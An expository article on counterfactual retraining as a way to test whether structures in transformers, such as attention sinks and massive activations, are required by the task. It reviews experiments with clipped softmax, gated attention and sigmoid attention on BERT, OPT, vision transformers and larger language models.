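# Counterfactual retraining: testing whether a neural network's internal structure is required by its task

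## What counterfactual retraining is and what question it asks

Counterfactual retraining is a method for finding out why a trained neural network has a particular internal structure. The researcher trains a new network for the same task, with one part of the training changed, and checks whether the structure forms again. If it does not, and the new network performs the task equally well, then the task does not require the structure.

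Attention in language models is one example. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers divide a fixed total of weight among the tokens read so far. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured a model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of that weight, averaged over the layers. A token that draws a large share of attention whatever its content is called an attention sink. Inspecting the model more closely cannot show whether predicting text requires a sink, because the model is the result of a single training run and contains no information about how other runs would have gone. So Qiu and colleagues also trained models with a learned gate in the attention layers. The first token's share was 4.8 percent in the gated models, which predicted text slightly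 better than the models without the gate.

A structure is any regularity inside the network that can be defined and measured, such as a recurring attention pattern or an extreme value that always appears in the same place. The task is the data and the standard by which an output counts as right. The recipe is everything else that fixes a training run, including the architecture, the normalization, the optimizer and its settings, the initial parameters and the random seed. The boundary between task and recipe is not always clear. A penalty that the experimenter adds to the training objective belongs to the recipe, since nobody wants it minimised for its own sake. The mix of long and short texts in the training data is harder to classify. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) name this mix as one of the main drivers of attention sinks. Whether the task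 or the recipe produced those sinks depends on whether the task is defined as predicting text with that particular mix of lengths or predicting text in general.

### Inside a training run

Many of the structures in dispute sit in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer holds a vector of numbers for every token, and each place in the vector is a channel. The layers do not replace this vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result, so that the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

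$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector before layer $i$, and $F_i$ is what that layer computes. Because layers only add to the stream, a large value that one layer writes stays there until another layer adds its negative. Sun and colleagues traced this in Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta whose stream passes through 64 blocks. The fourth block writes extreme values, called massive activations, into a few channels at a few tokens. These values stay almost unchanged through the middle of the network, and the 62nd block cancels them.

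Norm is a normalization layer, which rescales the vector before the next computation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of channels, so all vectors end up the same length. At a token with massive activations, a few channels account for nearly all of that length, so the other channels shrink towards zero and the next layer receives nearly the same input whatever the text. Normalizing before each layer, as in the formula above, is called pre-norm. Normalization can also be placed elsewhere or use a different formula, so it is a natural part of the recipe to change.

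Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token, all of them vectors. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give the head's output:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each token's query matches the keys of the tokens it can attend to, and $d$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the average of the values under those weights. Four tokens with equal scores get 0.25 each. If one score rises by 5, that token's weight becomes 0.98 and each of the others falls below 0.01. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) points out that a weight of exactly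 zero would need an infinite gap between scores. The weights must sum to one even at positions where the head has nothing useful to add. Gated attention loosens this constraint by multiplying the head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which can switch the head off.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures error. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss; a perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. The optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in each parameter. Its most important setting is the learning rate, which scales each step. The seed starts the random number generator, and so fixes the initial parameters and usually the order of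 the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can therefore produce different networks.

### The steps of the test

Before retraining, the experimenter has to choose a measure of the structure and a threshold for it, and different measures can lead to different conclusions. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) trained small language models to test whether massive activations would vanish if the residual stream no longer had to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. The changed architecture had two streams, one for intermediate work and one from which the model read out its prediction. One measure, which compared the largest channel with the median channel, fell from 28.3 in the standard model with 290 million parameters to 7.0 in the new readout stream. Another, which compared the dominant channel's size at the first token with its size over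 all tokens, rose from 1.01 to 3.36. Vemula concluded that the massive activation had come back, but an experimenter using only the first measure would have reported that three quarters of it was gone.

The next step is to make a change, which should affect only one part of the recipe. This is hard because new components usually add parameters, and a larger network may behave differently just because it is larger. When Qiu and colleagues added gates to their dense models, they narrowed other layers to keep the total number of parameters the same. Vemula designed the two-stream architecture to reduce to a standard transformer at one setting of its own gates, and confirmed that the two models' outputs agreed to within a thousandth at that setting.

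The new network trains on the same data with the same budget. Its performance must match the original's before the structure's absence can count as evidence that the task doesn't require it. Vemula points out that an outlier found in only one of two models might be there merely because that model trained a little better or worse. Average loss is the usual measure of performance, but it can hide a failure on a narrower skill, so Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

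Last, the experimenter measures the structure again and uses the threshold set at the start to decide whether it has persisted or disappeared. If it has disappeared, the experimenter also checks for relocation, in which another part of the network carries out the same function in a different form.

### Four things "required" can mean

The strongest claim is that any network that performs the task well must have the structure, whatever its architecture. A single good counterexample refutes this claim, but only a proof can establish it, however many networks are retrained. Such proofs exist for narrow families of tasks. For example, Vemula cites a proof that attention sinks are necessary for a class of computations that depend on a trigger. This does not imply that they are necessary for text in general.

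A structure may instead be necessary only for a given architecture. Some of the work that Vemula reviews derives attention sinks directly from the rule that softmax weights sum to one. If that derivation is right, sinks may be unavoidable in softmax attention but optional in a network of another design. Much of the disagreement over whether sinks are "functional" seems to come from comparing different architectures. One side shows that sinks are useful in a standard transformer and the other shows that a different transformer works without them, and both can be right.

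A network might also need a structure in order to learn, even if the trained network could do without it. One proposal in the literature is that massive activations regulate the flow of gradients during training, a role that no test of the final network could reveal. There is little evidence for this so far, and the closest result in Qiu and colleagues' experiments points the other way. At a high learning rate, their plain 48-layer model diverged, meaning that its loss stopped falling and training failed, whereas the version with a gate, which suppresses sinks, trained normally and reached a perplexity of 7.078. The gate changes other things too, so this does not show that sinks caused the divergence, but it counts against the view that a transformer needs sinks in order to learn.

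Finally, the training recipe may merely favour the structure. In that case, several solutions would work equally well, but this combination of optimizer, architecture and data tends to produce one of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reviews related research, including an account that attributes certain outliers to the optimizer rather than the architecture, and a study of how optimization, data, loss and architecture affect whether an attention sink appears. A structure that the recipe only favours can still appear every time the recipe is used. Sun and colleagues observe that basic design choices have stayed remarkably consistent across most major language models. Training these models is therefore close to repeating one experiment, so the presence of attention sinks in nearly all of them is weaker evidence of necessity than it seems.

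### Why removing the structure is not enough

Ablation is more common than counterfactual retraining and takes less compute. Researchers delete or clip the structure in a trained network and see what stops working. Vemula recounts that setting even a few of the largest massive activations to zero makes the model collapse. Yet changing the training can greatly reduce these activations with little or no loss in performance. Bondarenko and colleagues describe the same combination for outliers in an older family of models. Clipping the outliers in a trained network badly damages its performance, but networks trained from the start with a modified attention function have far smaller outliers and predict about as well or slightly better.

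During training, every later layer adjusts to the output of earlier layers, so the rest of the network comes to depend on the structure. Ablation measures that dependence in one trained network, but it doesn't show whether another network trained without the structure would perform worse.

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured the gap between ablation and retraining in convolutional networks that label each position in a long sequence. Tian removed blocks that widen the stretch of sequence each output can draw on from trained networks, and separately trained networks without those blocks from the start. Compared with retraining, ablation overstated the blocks' contribution 8.3-fold on simulated genomes and 16.1-fold on real human sequences from the 1000 Genomes collection. The blocks contained normalization layers that averaged along the whole sequence, which gave every position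 a summary of the entire input. Ablation removed part of this route along with the blocks, whereas networks trained without the blocks got the same summary through their remaining normalization layers. When Tian had the layers normalize each position separately, ablation and retraining nearly agreed.

These experiments measured how much a component contributed, which is slightly different from testing whether a structure re-forms. The size of the discrepancy is specific to networks with that kind of normalization, but the general worry does not depend on it. Tian also lists ways in which ablation errs in the opposite direction, making a component look less important than it is, because other components may duplicate it or compensate for its loss.

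Retraining produces a different network, so an engineer can't use it to predict what will happen if someone compresses or edits the one already in use. Ablation is the right tool for that.

### Names and origins

"Counterfactual retraining" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Vemula calls it an architectural intervention. Others call it training-time ablation, which can confuse readers because *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) uses that phrase for fine-tuning an already trained model with chosen features held at zero. "Ablation" alone is even more ambiguous. Sun and colleagues use it for training a model from scratch with a different normalization. Tian notes that it means deleting part of a trained network in interpretability research, but training a reduced architecture in the tables of architecture papers. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*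 (2025), most studies described as ablations remove the part before training, often to justify a new module rather than to learn how the network works inside.

The idea is older than its application to neural networks. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some distant point and letting it run again. He wrote that if every replay came out much like the original, then what happened "pretty much had to occur" (quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*). Gould expected the replays to differ and thought nobody could ever perform the experiment.

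Biologists have since performed Gould's experiment on a small scale, mostly with microbes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the results and notes that Gould had conflated two experiments. One restarts from identical conditions, so that only chance can change the outcome. For a neural network, this corresponds to changing only the seed. The other changes something at the start, such as a network's architecture or optimizer. In the best-known case, twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli* evolved in identical conditions for more than 65,000 generations, and only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Further replays showed that this ability depended on particular earlier mutations.

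Evolution looks more repeatable at some levels of description than at others. Blount and colleagues find that replicate populations tend to end up with similar overall fitness, but differ more in their traits and most in their genes. Populations that are equally fit in the environment where they evolved also often perform differently in other environments. Both findings have close parallels in retraining, where networks with the same loss can differ internally and can differ in ability on data unlike their training data.

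Counterfactual retraining also has roots in neuroscience. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) argue that trained networks let researchers ask why brains work as they do, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked how. The method is to train a network on a task that people perform, such as recognising what they see or hear, and check whether it comes to share some property of human behaviour or of the brain. If it does, the property may exist because the task requires it. This inference assumes that the task, and not some detail of how the network was built or trained, gave the network the property. Researchers can check this assumption by changing those details and training again.

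## Activation outliers in BERT, OPT and vision transformers

Bondarenko and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm came to counterfactual retraining because they wanted to store a transformer's activations as 8-bit integers, which use less memory and energy than floating-point numbers. Engineers call this conversion quantization. An 8-bit integer has 256 levels, which must cover the whole range of values in a layer. If most values lie between −2 and 2 but one reaches 735, neighbouring levels are almost 3 apart, and nearly everything except the outlier rounds to one of three numbers. Other engineers had adapted quantization to cope with outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues instead asked why training produces them, and changed the attention layers to see whether outliers would still form.

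### From an idle attention head to an outlier

They first inspected BERT-base, a Google language model with 109 million parameters, trained to fill in masked words. They counted an activation as an outlier if it lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. In the two layers they examined, outliers occurred in only seven channels, and over 97 percent of them fell on full stops, commas or the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The attention head linked to the worst of these channels put almost all its weight on the same tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream. Earlier studies of BERT had described this behaviour and called it a "no-op" (no operation).

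A vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, showed a similar pattern. Its outliers and attention were concentrated on uninformative patches, mostly in the background near the edge of the image.

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that the no-op causes the outliers, in four steps:

1. For some tokens, a head has nothing useful to add. It can leave them unchanged by putting nearly all its weight on a few uninformative tokens whose values have shrunk towards zero.
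2. All other tokens must then have weights close to zero, and softmax produces such weights only from large differences between scores. With 128 tokens, holding 127 of them at 0.0001 each takes a gap of 9.2 between the top score and the rest. Every further factor of ten adds 2.3 to the gap.
3. The scores depend on inputs that have passed through LayerNorm, a normalization that shrinks a large value along with the rest of its vector. For a wide gap to survive this, the previous layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, must output an extreme value.
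4. Since softmax never reaches exactly zero, the gradient never disappears. Training keeps widening the gap, and the outliers grow for as long as it continues.

Inspection supports the first step and shows that outliers and idle heads occur in the same places, but it can't show that one causes the other. The hypothesis predicts that if the model were retrained with heads that could output zero from inputs of ordinary size, the outliers would not form.

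### Two ways to output nothing

The first change replaces softmax with a clipped version:

$$\mathrm{clipped\_softmax}(x;\zeta,\gamma)=\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

Here $\zeta$ is at least 1 and $\gamma$ is at most 0. The formula stretches the weights from the range (0, 1) to the slightly wider range $(\gamma,\zeta)$, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, if four tokens have scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.948, 0.017, 0.017 and 0.017. With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, the formula multiplies each weight by 1.03 and subtracts 0.03. The first weight becomes 0.946, and the others become −0.012, which is clipped to exactly 0. Ordinary softmax would need an infinite gap between the scores to produce a weight of 0, but here a gap of 4 is enough. A clipped weight also passes back no gradient,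 so the growth described in the fourth step should stop.

Any softmax weight below $-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$ becomes zero (the paper prints this threshold without the minus sign). At the setting above, the threshold is 0.029. BERT's training texts in these experiments were 128 tokens long, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. These weights all become zero, so the head's output is exactly zero even though it hasn't singled out any token.

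The second change keeps softmax and adds a gate:

$$\mathrm{Gated\_attention}(x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x))\odot\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A small learned function $G$ computes one number for each token and head from that head's share of the input. The sigmoid turns this number into the gating factor, and $\odot$ denotes multiplication. If $G$ outputs −5, the factor is 0.007 and the head is practically off, whatever its attention weights. The simplest version of $G$ adds less than 0.009 percent to BERT-base's parameters, so a difference in size is unlikely to explain any effect.

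### Results on BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues trained each version of BERT-base from scratch twice, with different seeds, on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives their results for clipped softmax with $\zeta=1$. They averaged the largest activation over validation texts. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate the rest.

| γ | Perplexity | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Perplexity after 8-bit quantization |
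|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary softmax) | 4.49 | 735 | 3076 | 1294 |
| −0.003 | 4.46 | 688 | 2149 | 636 |
| −0.005 | 4.44 | 407 | 1963 | 75 |
| −0.01 | 4.35 | 198 | 1581 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 4.37 | 39 | 165 | 4.54 |
| −0.03 | 4.41 | 20 | 80 | 4.55 |
| −0.04 | 4.51 | 20 | 85 | 4.65 |

At $\gamma=-0.03$ the largest activation fell from 735 to 20 and perplexity improved slightly. Quantization had ruined the original model's performance but did almost no harm to this one. The best version of the gate gave a similar result, with a largest activation of 39 and a perplexity of 4.45 before quantization and 4.65 after.

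The dose dependence matters because the weak settings serve as controls. The model with $\gamma=-0.003$ uses the same modified attention function as the model with $\gamma=-0.03$ and differs only in that value, yet its largest activation was 688, almost the same as the original's. So altering the attention layer does not by itself remove the outliers. Clipping only at the upper end is a second control. With $\zeta=1.03$ and $\gamma=0$, large attention weights can become exactly 1 but small ones can't become 0, and the largest activation was still 741.

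The weak setting also raises a difficulty for the hypothesis as Bondarenko and colleagues word it. Even with $\gamma=-0.003$, a head can give 127 of 128 tokens a weight of exactly zero once the remaining token leads by a modest 5.3, yet the outliers still formed. The gate removes most of them even though it never reaches exactly zero. How easily a head can switch off therefore seems to matter more than whether it can produce an exact zero. Further experiments on a six-layer BERT fit this reading. Setting $\gamma=-\alpha/T$, where $T$ is the text length, worked at every length from 32 to 256 tokens if $\alpha$ was between 2 and 4. Once $\alpha$ is slightly above 1, evenly spread attention falls below the threshold, so a head can switch off without any token leading.

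### OPT and vision transformers

Bondarenko and colleagues repeated the test on OPT-125M, a small version of a Meta language model that predicts the next token, and on a ViT with 22 million parameters that classifies images. In their summary of results, the modified models often differ from the originals in a second way. For OPT, they added weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero during training, on LayerNorm's scaling factors. For the ViT, they added a LayerNorm directly after the step that turns image patches into vectors. Their appendix reports enough runs to separate the effects of the two changes to each model. The table shows perplexity for OPT and accuracy for the ViT.

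| Model | Second change | Attention | Performance | Largest activation | Kurtosis | After 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | none | ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 1777 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | none | gated | 15.50 | 36 | 59 | 16.25 |
| OPT-125M | weight decay | ordinary | 15.96 | 88 | 2080 | 39.46 |
| OPT-125M | weight decay | gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 19 | 16.02 |
| OPT-125M | weight decay | clipped | 16.29 | 63 | 19727 | 37.22 |
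| ViT | none | ordinary | 80.75% | 359 | 1018 | 69.24% |
| ViT | none | gated | 80.62% | 86 | 23 | 79.16% |
| ViT | none | clipped | 80.24% | 69 | 26 | 78.71% |
| ViT | extra LayerNorm | ordinary | 80.98% | 81 | 25 | 79.62% |
| ViT | extra LayerNorm | gated | 81.01% | 80 | 20 | 79.82% |
| ViT | extra LayerNorm | clipped | 80.89% | 74 | 23 | 79.77% |

In OPT, the gate cut the largest activation about tenfold with or without weight decay, and it improved perplexity. Compared with the ordinary model with the same weight decay, the clipped softmax model had only a slightly smaller largest activation, nine times higher kurtosis, and worse perplexity. The gated model shows that predicting the next token does not require outliers, so this failure came from clipped softmax rather than the task. Testing only clipped softmax might have led to the wrong conclusion that the task requires them.

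Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this failure. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, suggest one. A token in OPT attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the first token attends to one token and the last to 512, yet $\gamma$ is the same for both. When they made $\gamma$ depend on position, perplexity returned to 15.86, but the largest activation rose back to 241. One would expect this rise from the BERT results, because Liao and Monz's values of $\gamma$ were tiny, about −0.1 divided by the token's position. Neither paper reports an OPT model with clipped softmax that both matched the original's perplexity and lacked outliers.

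The ViT results are harder to interpret. Gating or clipping attention alone reduced the largest activation to about a quarter of its original size or less, and lowered accuracy slightly. The extra LayerNorm alone did just as well, and adding gating or clipping to it made little difference. Bondarenko and colleagues noticed that distinct outliers already appeared right after the patch step, before any attention layer, so idle heads can't be the whole explanation in this network. The largest activation also didn't fall steadily as clipping got stronger. In shorter runs without the extra LayerNorm, it was 426 with ordinary softmax, 99 at $\gamma=-0.003$, 391 at −0.01 and 197 at −0.03. The last setting reduced accuracy from 78.8 to 70.3 percent.

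The gate was also less effective in larger models. In OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced the largest activation from 428 to 67, while perplexity barely changed, from 12.13 to 12.21. Quantization still raised the gated model's perplexity to 30, compared with 990 for the ordinary model.

### Why clipping a finished model gives the opposite answer

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, had already ablated two of BERT-base's seven outlier channels by setting their scale and shift to zero in the last normalization of every layer. This changed 48 of the model's roughly 109 million parameters and raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53 (perplexity from about 10 to 93). Zeroing 48 random parameters of the same kind raised the loss only to 2.31.

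They also trained BERT further on specific language tasks (fine-tuning) and varied when they disabled the two channels. Disabling them after fine-tuning cut the score on a sentence-similarity task by 44.1 points. Disabling them before fine-tuning cut it by only 1.6 points, and no task in the set lost more than 2.9 points. The rest of the network compensated almost completely within four passes through the fine-tuning data. This experiment, which falls between ablation and retraining, shows that dependence on an outlier can fade quickly once training resumes.

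Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, performed both kinds of test. In Llama 2 7B they set four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.0 to 36.8 percent, and perplexity became infinite. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing. The later layers evidently depend on these activations as constants that carry no information about the particular text.

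Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, with an extra learned key and value in every attention head. These belonged to no token, and the network could store its constants in them. It performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 and formed no massive activations. This is consistent with the ablation result, because the ablation removed a constant that later layers relied on, whereas the retrained network had learned to store it elsewhere. However, the two experiments used different models, and the retrained one was much smaller.

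Ablation does not always cause a collapse. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) zeroed massive activations in a wider range of models and found severe damage in some, including Llama 2 7B, but little or none in others, such as Falcon-2-11B. It found no clear indicator that separates the two groups. Also, not all these papers measure quite the same thing. Outlier features, unlike massive activations, are large across many tokens, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the two occur in entirely different channels in Llama 2 7B.

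### Whether performance really matched

Bondarenko and colleagues judged their language models by perplexity on sequences of the same length as those used in training. Liao and Monz repeated the BERT-base experiment and confirmed that clipped softmax removes most of the outliers and slightly improves perplexity. They also fine-tuned both models on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, where the original averaged 81.7 and the clipped model 68.2. On the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the clipped model scored 37.6, compared with 61.6 for the original.

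They attribute part of the gap to text length. Training used $\gamma=-0.025$, a value chosen for 128 tokens, but fine-tuning texts vary in length. At 128 tokens, a head with evenly spread attention outputs nothing. At 32 tokens, each weight is 1/32, which is above the threshold, and the same head has a total weight of 0.225 after clipping. Accordingly, the clipped model was more accurate at filling in masked words on texts of 128 tokens (69.0 versus 68.4 percent) but less accurate on texts of 32 (57.0 versus 59.4 percent). A version that adjusts $\gamma$ to the length raised the GLUE average only to 73.8, so length cannot fully explain the gap.

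Liao and Monz's result weakens the claim that BERT performs equally well without outliers. The claim holds at a fixed text length, but clipped softmax fails the condition of matched performance when the model must also transfer to other tasks. The result doesn't show that transfer requires outliers, because Liao and Monz did not test the gate, whose effect on a head's output has no built-in dependence on text length.

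### What survives retraining

The attention patterns of the retrained BERT models still include no-ops. With clipped softmax, a head leaves a token unchanged by giving the other tokens very small or zero weights. With the gate, the gating factor produces much of the no-op, and the attention weights look quite different. Bondarenko and colleagues base this on example texts and don't count how often it happens, but it is mathematically plausible. Suppose a head gives weight $s$ to a token whose value is nearly zero. Its output is then about $(1-s)$ times the average of the other values, which is what a gate with factor $1-s$ would produce. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) identifies the weight on a sink with an implicit gate in this way. Retraining removed the outliers, but a component designed for the purpose took over their function. The experiment leaves open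 whether the task requires the no-op, because neither change prevents it.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish no-op sinks, whose values are near zero, from "broadcast" sinks, which add the same substantial vector to many tokens. In existing vision transformers, zeroing a no-op sink's value changed the final output very little, while zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed it substantially. They also trained a larger ViT with and without a gate. With the gate, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, as Bondarenko and colleagues would predict, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Performance stayed close to the original's, slightly better on image classification and slightly worse on one test of labelling image regions. An experimenter who counted both kinds together would have reported that gating increased the number of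 sinks. Gates have since been used in much larger language models, where their effect on sinks has been clearer.

### How the hypothesis has held up

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly traces outliers to softmax and interprets them as a way of scaling attention to suit the context. Adding explicit scaling of this kind removed the outliers and improved convergence. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats the success of gates and modified softmax functions as strong causal support for the no-op theory, but notes that the theory does not yet explain how attention scores and shrinking values reinforce each other during training.

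Concentrated attention and outliers are less closely linked than the four steps imply. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes language models trained with a mask that strengthens the sink at the first token. These models had stronger sinks than the ordinary model, but the vectors in their residual streams were much smaller. A head can evidently concentrate its attention without the extreme inputs that the third step requires, although ordinary training favours producing sinks through outliers.

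The size of the outliers also depends on settings outside the attention layer. Liao and Monz trained ordinary BERT-base on the same kind of data as Bondarenko and colleagues, but with a larger batch and a learning rate seven times higher. Its largest activation reached 3857, compared with 735 for Bondarenko and colleagues. Liao and Monz's BERT-large, trained at the lower learning rate, reached only 151. These runs differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but they make the optimizer and its settings obvious things to vary next.

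## Which design choices produce attention sinks and massive activations

In most large language models, the same token, usually the first, receives the most attention and carries the massive activations. Because nearly every model has both structures, inspection can't settle whether one causes the other, but retraining with a changed design can. If the change removes only one structure, the other does not depend on it.

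### Attention weights that need not sum to one

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained many small language models, each with one change from a standard model. The standard model used the Llama 2 design and had 10 layers, 8 heads per layer and about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings. They trained it on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average over a 64-token text. In the standard model, 18.2 percent of heads had a sink. The sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run.

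To test whether sinks come from the rule that attention weights sum to one, Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid:

$$o_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\le i}\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_j$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's output at token $i$. If $Z_i=1$, each weight is independent of the others, so a head can make its output nearly zero by giving every token a weight near zero. If $Z_i$ is the sum of the sigmoids, the weights sum to one again.

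| Attention | Weights sum to one | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in the normalizer $Z_i$, so the sum-to-one rule produces the sinks here, not the exponential. The unnormalized model also had no massive activations.

Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison in models with a billion parameters. Replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, again without massive activations. The loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax, so perplexity was about 3 percent higher. A language model of this size can evidently work without sinks, though it performs slightly worse, and two model sizes are too few to tell whether the gap grows with scale. Some other replacements for softmax prevented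 sinks in the small models, but several of them had losses between 3.85 and 3.99, so they are weak evidence about what the task requires.

A milder change kept softmax but scaled its attention weights to sum to 0.2. The share of heads with a sink fell to 9.4 percent, with a loss of 3.72. Scaling the weights by 0.2 has the same effect as scaling the matrix that processes the heads' outputs by 0.2. Gu and colleagues prove that under AdamW, a widely used optimizer, ordinary softmax would produce the same training run if that matrix started with parameters one fifth as large and had a fifth of the learning rate and five times the weight decay (plus an adjustment to a small numerical constant). The same experiment can therefore be described as a change to the architecture or as a change to the initialization and optimizer settings.

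### Moving the sink

Gu and colleagues also gave every head an extra learned key, as Sun, Chen and colleagues had done in GPT-2, but fixed its value vector at zero. In the resulting model, 73.3 percent of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. The loss was 3.72 and there were no massive activations. The sinks had moved to the extra key, but an experimenter who looked only at the first token would have recorded that they had disappeared.

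The next experiment fixed the extra value at a nonzero vector and varied its length. As the vector grew, attention moved back to the first token. At a length of 20, only 1.5 percent of heads had a sink on the extra key and 25.9 percent had one on the first token, while the loss was still 3.71. Massive activations also returned. A sink seems to form wherever a key can attract attention while its value adds little to the output.

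The first token is special because it can attend only to itself, but changes to the training data can move the sink to another token. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, 27.0 percent of heads had a sink on it, more than before, so the sink does not depend on the token's meaning. When they randomized the first two tokens, 14.1 percent of heads had a sink on the second token and 2.0 percent had one on the first. When they put the same token third in every text, 69.6 percent of heads had a sink on that token and none had one on the first.

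The loss also affects where the sink forms. Ordinary training never scores a prediction of the first token, because nothing precedes it. When Gu and colleagues exempted the first five tokens from the loss, the sink formed on one of those five, not always the first, and the massive activations moved to the same token.

The data and the loss belong to the task, so these runs show that the task influences where the sink forms. Many design changes made little difference. Sinks formed with every method of representing word order that Gu and colleagues tried, and also when the model had no such method. They formed with one head per layer as well as with eight. They also formed in a post-norm model, which normalizes the residual stream after each addition. There the extreme values still arose within layers, but normalization removed them before the next layer. However, sinks hardly formed when the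 training set contained only 50 or 100 million tokens, even though the number of training steps was the same.

### A gate on each head's output

Qiu and colleagues kept softmax and added gates that give the heads another way to output nothing. Their main experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks and uses only a few of them for any one token. It had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion active at a time, and they trained each version on 400 billion tokens. The most effective gate resembles the one Bondarenko and colleagues added to BERT, but it computes its factors from the current token's whole normalized vector instead of each head's share of it. It can use a separate factor for every channel of a head's output or a single factor for the whole head. They also tried weaker variants. One shares its factors among heads,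 one acts on the values before the head averages them, one learns factors that are the same for every input, and one can't produce a factor below 0.5.

| Gate | Average factor | Attention to first token | Largest activation (mean over layers) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1053 | 6.026 |
| Output, per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output, per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
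| Values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Output, shared among heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Output, factors from 0.5 to 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The weaker variants, which also add a gate, serve as controls. The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can come close to zero, depends on the current token and differs between heads. A gate that can at most halve a head's output leaves both the sink and the massive activations almost unchanged.

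The gate on values separates the two structures. It cut the largest activation more than eightfold, but the first token still received 29.7 percent of attention. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, gives an identity that helps explain why the sink remains. Let $a_{ij}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $g_j$ the gate factor on token $j$'s value. Write $S_i=\sum_j g_j a_{ij}$ for the share of attention left after gating, and $b_{ij}=g_j a_{ij}/S_i$ for the gated weights, rescaled to sum to one. The head's gated output is then

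$$S_i\sum_j b_{ij}\,v_j$$

so the gate amounts to redistributing attention and then scaling the output by $S_i$. Suppose the first token has a gate factor of 0.01 and all others have a factor of 1. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token has $S_i=0.9\times0.01+0.1=0.109$, so it is mostly off. A head that puts none there has $S_i=1$. The gate factor is the same for every later token, so the head can switch off for some tokens and not others only by changing how much attention it pays to the first token, which is to say by using a sink. In Wang's own models, with 10 to 350 million parameters, a gate computed from each value alone likewise left the sink in place, while a mechanism under the control of the current token removed it.

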